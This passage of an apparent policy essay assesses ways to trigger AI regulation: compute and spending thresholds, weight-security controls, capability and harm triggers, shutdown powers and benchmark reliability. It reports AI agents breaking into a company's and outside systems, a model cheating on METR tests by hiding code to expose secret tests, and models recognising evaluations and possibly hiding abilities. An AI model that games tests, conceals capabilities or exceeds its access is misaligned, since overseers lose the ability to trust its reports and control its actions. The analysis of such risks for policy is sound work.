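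They also expected the number of new models above each figure to increase every year. This was already beginning in the EU in 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Some of the pressure came from national industrial interests, but the complaint had a sound basis, because many of the models above 10²⁵ are no longer among the most advanced.

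The harm from this over-inclusion depends on which duties the threshold triggers. Suppose 300 models crossed it in one year, far more than the forecast implies. If an official spent two days on each notice, the notices would occupy about three people full-time. If every model also needed ten outside assessors for eight weeks, the assessments would occupy about 520, and the people who understand dangerous capabilities would spend most of their time on unremarkable models.

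Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That number is manageable, but developers could not tell whether their models were covered unless a regulator published the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Like the EU's moving standard, a relative threshold also stops covering models that are still dangerous once larger ones appear.

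### Whether to keep the thresholds

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan, argues against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). He contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which places stricter rules on larger US banks. Banks generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape the rules. But compute is a cost that companies already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

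Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. If they raise the threshold along with the frontier, they supervise only the biggest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they keep it fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. He recommends dropping compute as a trigger for regulating models, though he would still allow reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute.

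*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the Canadian language model developer Cohere, questions the link between compute and risk. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then Cohere's head of research. Data quality, model design and later tuning all affect what a model can do, and its risk also depends on where people use it. The paper compares compute with thresholds that work well, such as low birth weight in medicine, where good evidence clearly links the measure to harm. It also warns that developers may game the compute figure, and asks for thresholds that change over time.

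One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Despite the difference in size, Falcon took only about five times as much compute by the Commission's formula, because Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. The example shows that compute is an unreliable guide to ability, but it is weak evidence about the frontier because both models are well below 10²⁵. Cohere also sells models to businesses and has an interest in lighter rules, though Epoch, a more neutral source, has a finding about GPT-5 that supports its argument.

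Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way to update it. Lennart Heim, a co-author of that article, and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper that regulators should use compute to decide which models developers must report and which need closer examination, but should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Transformer proposes the same two stages, with restrictions only on models that fail the tests.

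The two sides therefore disagree less about compute than about how much of a law should depend on it. In the EU, passing the threshold triggers duties to assess and mitigate risks as well as to notify. A developer must mitigate only the risks it finds, which limits the burden if the model is harmless, but it must do the assessment either way.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that which companies lead and how much they spend change more slowly than the models do, and that legislators can follow company accounts more easily than training methods. The duties would also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee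 sabotaging a company's safety systems, or a stolen technique that lets a rival build a powerful model cheaply.

American laws already do this in part. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 would have covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 uses company revenue instead of compute cost. The committee added a threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final Act raised it to $500 million. A company above that threshold has obligations only if it also passes 10²⁶ operations, so revenue narrows the group that compute identifies.

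A revenue threshold is easy to verify but, unlike a spending threshold, can miss a company that spends investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. If such a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California would require it to produce a transparency report but not a safety framework.

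Spending triggers have weaknesses too. The company has to separate AI research from its other costs, and a large technology group could assign the cost of shared data centres to whichever budget suits it. A fixed dollar threshold will also become outdated as budgets grow. A developer that spends $125 million and doubles its budget every year reaches $1 billion in three years. Like a compute threshold, a spending trigger misses a small company that uses distillation or freely available weights to build a dangerous model cheaply.

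Still, a spending trigger would have worked better for GPT-5, because OpenAI would have qualified however it divided computing operations between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best argument for keeping a compute threshold as well is that a large training run has a definite start date, and a regulator cannot learn from a company's annual accounts that one is about to begin.

### A narrow rule for notification

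A compute threshold is worth setting as a fixed rule when crossing it triggers only a notice. The rule could require developers to notify the regulator before starting any training run they expect to pass the threshold, and within two weeks if a smaller run grows past it. It should apply whether or not the developer plans to release the model. The notice could state the estimated compute, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, the planned dates, and whether the developer will use the model internally. With notice before training starts, a 117-day run would give the regulator nearly four months to arrange access for assessors.

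Companies that spend above a set threshold could send a similar notice for every major model, regardless of its compute. This would cover most of the small, distilled and heavily tuned models that leading developers build. Like any trigger based on budget, it would miss an unknown company with a low-cost method.

A compute threshold for notification can be low because a developer whose model turns out to be ordinary has only filled in a short form. Developers also gain little by keeping a run just below the threshold. They need no procedure for rebuttal, since filing a notice doesn't imply that a model is dangerous. If capable models need less compute over time, the regulator will be notified of fewer of the models that matter, which is a reason to revise the threshold. But even under an outdated threshold, a notice gives the regulator accurate information about a large training run.

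The same figure is a poor basis for deciding how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs. A poorly chosen threshold does much more harm when used this way, because a model can gain or lose a whole set of protections by crossing it, with no change in what the model can do. The general duty should therefore apply both above and below the threshold, and a developer should not be able to cite a total below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as evidence that its model was safe.

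## Security controls, capability triggers and harm thresholds

If a compute total is a poor guide to the safeguards a model needs, lawmakers need another way to set them. They can specify safeguards directly, as rules on protecting model weights do, or make them depend on what a model can do or how much harm it might cause. None of these approaches can consist entirely of fixed rules, but parts of each can be fixed.

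### Securing model weights

Schuett and colleagues put security controls in the middle of their range from principles to rules because systems differ but national security experts already know a lot about attackers. In 2024 researchers were still unsure which AI-specific attacks would work and which defences would stop them, but experts had written fairly prescriptive guidance.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It also sets five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop.

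| RAND level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

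The report recommends measures for each level, but the level itself is a goal, because it specifies which attackers the developer must keep out, not how. AI is changing what it takes to meet that goal. If "several months" means three, a level 3 team has 30 person-months of skilled labour and a level 4 operation has 1,200, or 40 times as much. If AI agents let each attacker do the work of 40, a criminal gang could match the labour of a state agency, though not its legal cover or its access to communications networks. A law requiring level 3 would still make sense then, but one that copied RAND's 2024 list of level 3 measures might protect against very little.

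The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by requiring each signatory to set a "Security Goal". The signatory must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and take account of its models' current and likely future capabilities. A March 2025 draft named RAND's level 3 as a minimum, but the drafters removed it. An appendix lists specific measures, many of which a signatory may replace with others that achieve the same objective. This is similar to the British nuclear regulator's power to approve a different retention period, except that signatories don't need approval in advance.

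The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is sensible, since a thief would gain little. But it means that one company can end another's security duties by releasing a model's weights. Somebody also has to compare the two models' abilities before the exemption can apply.

Some controls would be much the same whoever the attacker was:

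| Control | What an inspector can check | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Register of every copy of the weights | Whether the register matches the storage systems | Fixed rule |
| Log of every access | Whether the log is complete and out of reach of those it covers | Fixed rule |
| Approval by two people before a copy leaves secure storage | The two approvals | Fixed rule |
| Vetting of staff with access | A completed check for each person | Fixed rule, with the depth of vetting left open |
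| Cap on how fast data can leave the system | Network settings | Fixed duty to have a cap, with the figure left open |
| Deadline for repairing known software flaws | Repair records | Figure set by an agency that can shorten it quickly |
| Confining AI agents | Results of attempts to break out | General duty |
| Stopping a given class of attacker | Results of simulated attacks | General duty |

The first four are based on practices that banks and armed forces have followed for decades. They limit what one person can do once inside, so they don't depend on predicting how an attacker gets in. But they are only minimum requirements. An attacker who takes over two approvers' accounts can satisfy the approval rule, and logs help only if someone reads them.

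The data cap shows how a figure can become outdated even when the control is sound. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a thief can smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft takes 200 days. Storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, cuts that to 50 days. A cap chosen for one model could therefore be far too high for the next. AI could make repair deadlines outdated more directly. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal bodies two weeks by default to repair newly discovered flaws that attackers were already exploiting, which is a long time if an AI agent can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours.

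Lawmakers should also write these rules to cover accounts used by AI agents, not just people. Vetting staff does not address the risk from an AI agent with access to the company's systems, and OpenAI's agents kept compromising its internal systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A rule requiring two "employees" to approve a transfer should state that an agent cannot be one of them, and a rule on logging access should cover agents as well as staff.

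For the remaining controls, a law can at least require testing. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill (Anthropic, 2026) would give developers a general duty to run a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise". It would also require regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, and have developers tell the government what categories of weakness the tests found and how far repairs had progressed. An agency could easily check that the tests took place, but a clean result would be weak evidence unless the agency had some idea how good the attackers were. The framework would also hold outside evaluators with privileged access to matching security standards. Without such a requirement, any law that gives outsiders access would leave an obvious security gap.

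### Capability triggers

A capability trigger has the form "if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y". Its advantage is that safeguards depend on how dangerous a model is rather than how large it is, so a small model that can help make a weapon still gets them. Anthropic's framework applies only above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

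The developers already use such triggers in their own policies. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Policy and danger | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
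|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
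| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons | CB-2: significantly helps stronger teams to make new weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds are close enough that one statute could plausibly cover both companies. Both distinguish known weapons from new ones and consider the user's skill. The cyber thresholds are not as close, because Anthropic's February policy had no numbered equivalent to OpenAI's.

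OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, it placed the model at that level, the first time it had done so. It began a limited release two days later and gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later that month, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These results don't show which model is more dangerous, because they concern different abilities and a company with no formal threshold for an ability can't report that a model has crossed one.

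A company can still release a model it has labelled "Critical" if it judges that the safeguards its policy requires at that level are good enough. A law that only required safeguards at "Critical" would therefore rely on OpenAI's definition of the term, OpenAI's testing and OpenAI's opinion of its own safeguards, and OpenAI could change the definition.

### Writing a trigger without fixing the test

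A legislator could define a dangerous ability by its effect and let the developer choose the test. The definition would need to specify whom the model helps, what it enables them to do, and the baseline for comparison. OpenAI's biological threshold measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and that fixed date is worth copying. If the baseline is whatever is freely available today, each new model raises it for the next, and a dangerous model can pass because similarly dangerous models are already available.

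Loose definitions are a hazard because they leave unclear which models a rule covers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, its definition includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems without authorisation in July, and most developers now use their models to speed up research. If any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover products already on sale. If a model had to meet all of them, an official would still need to decide how much acceleration or resistance to shutdown counts.

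The law also has to say what happens when the evidence is unclear. If safeguards apply only once a developer has established that its model has a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid them by testing badly. If they apply unless the developer can rule that capability out, it has a reason to test well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both already worked this way. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had settled the question. As models improve, though, fewer developers will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities, and the trigger may end up covering every frontier model. It would then work much like a rule that applies to everyone, which may be right for the most dangerous capabilities.

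Several things around the test can be fixed:

- The developer must write down its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them before it trains the model.
- It may not loosen a threshold for a model that it has already started testing. Changes would apply only to later models.
- It must tell the regulator within a set number of days, say five, that a model has crossed a threshold or that it can't rule this out.
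- It must not release the model, or give it wider use inside the company, until a named executive has signed that the safeguards are in place.

Schuett and colleagues would accept the first rule. They thought that legislators, regulators and standards bodies did not know enough in 2024 to set the thresholds themselves, but that a law could be at least as specific as the commitments 16 companies made at that year's Seoul AI summit, which included setting thresholds. The second rule matters most for a company under commercial pressure, because it is most tempted to redefine a threshold just after a valuable model has crossed it.

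The trigger is still not a fixed rule, because whether a model "significantly helps" a novice is a matter of judgement on which competent evaluators may disagree. But a regulator that reviewed the developer's reasons would at least know when the question arose, which threshold applied and who answered it.

### The 50-casualty and $1 billion figures

Harm thresholds seem to offer the precision that capability triggers lack. Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

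Anthropic took the figures from California, and other legislators had used different ones:

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the figures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Define the harm that developers must guard against |
| New York RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion | Same |
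| California SB 53, final RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Define the risks that safety frameworks and reports must cover |
| Great American AI Act, a federal draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Limit when a court may stop a model |

In the state laws, the number mostly decides what a developer must write about, so if it is somewhat too low, developers only have to write a little more. According to Roll Call, the Great American AI Act would have had developers state the thresholds they used to judge whether a model posed such a risk. In Anthropic's draft, the government can act only if the same number is met, so setting it too high could leave a dangerous model running.

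The threshold of fifty deaths will mean the same in 2040 as it does now, whatever AI systems look like by then. Rising prices would gradually make the $1 billion threshold easier to meet unless the law adjusted it. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will buy what about $744 million buys today.

But neither number measures anything about the model. Unlike an inspector reading a radiation badge, an official who wants to stop a model has to estimate harm that hasn't happened, and the law specifies how large that harm must be but not how probable. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of killing 40 people, and another has a 0.1% chance of killing 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 24 for the first and 100 for the second. The first model's potential harm falls below the legal threshold even though a disaster is likely. The second's far exceeds it, but a judge might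 well decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance is neither foreseeable nor imminent. The outcome depends on how the judge interprets those two words and whose forecast the judge believes.

A legislator could add a probability, for example by covering any model with more than a 1% chance a year of causing such harm. That would settle what the law meant, but nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1% from 0.1%. Nuclear regulators can limit the yearly chance of core damage because engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Without such data for AI, disputes over whether the law covers a model would mostly become disputes over the assumptions behind the estimate.

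### Whether the figures are too high

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on the blog thezvi, that the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the draft bill's thresholds and would have triggered nothing, although any reasonable person would accept that the company should have had to report it.

The objection is partly unfair. The figures in the draft govern when the government can stop a model, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says a separate provision requires developers to report a model that breaks out and gains access to outside systems. The test also covers future harm, so a court could act before anyone had suffered a loss. But it is hard to see how the Commerce Department could have met the test in July, when it would have had to persuade a judge that agents trying to learn how a scoring program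 worked were about to cause $1 billion in damage. In hindsight they weren't, but a government that could not interrupt hundreds of agents while they attacked another company would seem to have too little power.

Cimino, quoted by Mowshowitz, defends the figures on the grounds that they came directly from existing Californian standards, don't relieve companies of liability, and leave the government's other tools alone. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His first point explains where the figures came from but doesn't justify using them for a different purpose. His third is disputed. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the draft expressly prohibits any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Cimino says that it does not replace export controls or national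 security powers. If both are right, the government could still restrict a model's export but could not suspend it, and the events of June showed that this distinction can mean little in practice.

Cutting the threshold to ten deaths and $100 million would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because the difficulty was forecasting serious harm at all. Letting the government act on events it can observe would be more useful. If an agent has entered an outsider's systems and is still there, or a developer can't account for every running copy of its model, the government could order a short halt without estimating casualties. The harm threshold would then apply only to longer orders.

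### Powers to stop a model

How much the threshold matters also depends on who applies it and how quickly.

| Proposal | Who decides | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the two figures, from one of three causes | Release or use, including internal use |
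| AI Kill Switch Act (planned by Representative Ted Lieu) | Secretary of Homeland Security | AI systems have caused certain catastrophic incidents | The systems concerned |
| Anthropic's June framework, as an option | A government agency, which might have to go through a court | Missing reports, poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | New releases and, in extreme cases, models already in use |

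Lieu's planned bill has the clearest trigger because the trigger is a catastrophe that has already happened, which no one has to forecast. However, the order under the bill would come too late for the first victims. The other proposals can prevent harm only by relying on someone's prediction.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that under the draft bill the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Correcting this omission would be easy and probably matters more than the choice between harm thresholds of 50 deaths and 20. Hashim adds that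 the draft would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Mowshowitz, eight states are asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

Cimino compares the draft's procedure with the court orders that governments can already seek over urgent dangers at work or from chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also notes that the workplace law lets a court halt work temporarily without first notifying the employer. If a harm can't be reversed, waiting until it is "imminent" may be too late, since an order to the developer can't stop a model that has already copied itself elsewhere.

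There is a respectable argument on the other side. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, an earlier post on the same blog, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. Bullock thinks the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but allows that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its Fable model which, as LawAI describes it, amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public. Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls the day before, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington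 block?*

No statutory harm threshold applied to that decision, and no judge had to approve it first. LawAI takes no position on whether the decision was wise, since people disagree about how serious the model's flaw was, but it calls the result a de facto licensing regime and an urgent reason for Congress to legislate. Mowshowitz, who wants faster powers than Anthropic does, also thinks a formal procedure with a quick court challenge would be better, so the two sides agree on more than their dispute over the draft suggests.

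Anthropic's June framework suggests that in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, an agency's order could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to stop would still take judgement, but the legislature can fix when the order expires, require written reasons and set the court's deadline. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have had to lift the June suspension by 26 June or show a judge its evidence.

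The legislature can also fix a shutdown requirement in advance. Lieu's bill would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems. An inspector could check this with a drill, asking the developer to stop every running copy of a model, including those its own staff use, and timing how long it takes. The drill would also test whether the developer can find all the copies, as it would have to if ordered to stop the model.

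## Evaluation methods and benchmark scores

A capability trigger usually leaves the choice of test to the developer, but a legislature could instead name the test and the score. Suppose a law passed in July 2025 had required stricter safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more on a named benchmark. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of marking the answers, so an inspector would only have to compare two numbers. The European and state laws contain no such clause, but the public record of the past two years is complete enough to work out how well one would have worked.

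Most benchmarks with a long record test mathematics, programming or puzzle-solving rather than the ability to cause harm. A law might still use them as proxies for general ability. Tests of dangerous skills can fail in the same ways. For example, OpenAI already claims a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark.

### Saturation

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 is the hardest group.

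| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the other two come from Epoch. The last score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch kept private in the corrected set. Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

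If the imagined law had named Tier 4, it would have covered neither GPT-5 Pro nor GPT-5.4 Pro. It would have covered Astra by September 2026, and once rival models caught up, it would have covered every frontier model without distinguishing between them. Raising the pass mark to 95% would not have helped for long, because a benchmark cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score.

Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after its launch. According to the durability formula, a legislature that took two years to name each replacement would have an outdated test in law 63% of the time.

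The replacement would also need a new pass mark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, on a budget of $300 a problem. Astra solved two, a score of 3%. Because Astra scores 97.6% on another Epoch test, a statutory pass mark such as 50% is meaningful only for the test it was written for.

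METR had the same trouble with its software tasks. It summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 when it described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

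### Defective questions

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fix to an open-source program. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove bad ones.

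SWE-bench Verified still contained faulty tasks after screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

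Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that worked only from the descriptions might not have scored much above 84%, however skilled it was. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A legal threshold of 85% might never have applied to anyone, and a regulator could have mistaken the plateau for a limit of the technology.

The audit also found an error that raised scores. Every model that OpenAI checked for it, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions, which means that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description left out, and the model recalled it from a program's release notes. Nobody could separate the effect of this exposure from that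 of the bad tests, which lowered scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. A legislature that took this advice would have regretted it within the year, because OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Scores on the set had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. The engineers offered one explanation, that about 9% of all the tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

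OpenAI is not a neutral judge of these tests because it sells models that compete on them. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its AI model rankings because some models copied the solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

FrontierMath had faults too, although mathematicians had written and vetted it. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In that update, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that earlier, in January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its marking program for one Tier 4 problem and raised the scores of five model versions. One problem was worth about two percentage points, so a developer just below a legally required pass mark could have reached it without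 changing its model.

### The software around the model

A test score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and decides what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and its scores reflect how few moves a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

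| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the imagined law, the developer could have truthfully reported any of these twelve numbers. At medium effort, Astra scores below the 50% line on the Standard harness and nearly 100% on the other. Even careful readers confuse scores from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the harnesses were different.

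A statute could also name the harness, but each choice has drawbacks. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, but it understates what people can do with a product that has better memory. OpenAI made this complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game afresh. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra bear out the technical point.

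This weak elicitation was accidental, but a developer that wants to avoid safeguards may be careless on purpose. Even a second attempt at a test can reveal more capability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. An attacker can try as often as the budget allows, so a safety test that counts only single attempts can understate the capability the regulator cares about.

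The gap varies too much for a law to correct it with a fixed multiplier. Better settings nearly tripled Sol's score. They raised Astra's score by about half at maximum effort and more than quintupled it at low effort.

### Whether cheating counts

Even after choosing the tasks and the harness, an evaluator must decide how to score answers that the model obtained by cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

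| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. If the legal trigger had been 40 hours, or one working week, the usual method would have put Sol below it and either of the other methods would have put Sol above it.

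If a law required METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, a model that cheated more would score lower and so need fewer safeguards. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR called none of the three resulting figures robust. It used other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. A law that fixed the method would be meant to make this kind of expert judgement on mixed evidence unnecessary.

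METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A test author could therefore change the legal result by rewriting a sentence in a prompt or task.

### Tests that the subject recognises

The official American emissions test runs a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published speed schedule. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. The cars used their emission controls in full during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the fraud, because the cars complied whenever they were tested. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy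 after driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment attached.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, because test tasks often look artificial and its training data may describe the test. In the case of the unmentioned parameter, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the prediction "Hidden tests will check new behavior." METR reports that Sol also reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may follow the rules more carefully than it otherwise would, or hide an ability, in which case its score reflects only how it behaves when tested.

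This makes good results hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it, since the same monitoring might also catch something worse. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to conceal them. No score can show whether such a model has fewer faults or is hiding them.

European regulators responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal by adding tests on public roads, where traffic and weather vary. The equivalent for AI is to vary the tests and check the results against records of ordinary use. The EU Code already expects signatories to monitor their models after release, and a regulator could compare how often a model breaks instructions in tests and in logs of real work. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests.

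### The European wording

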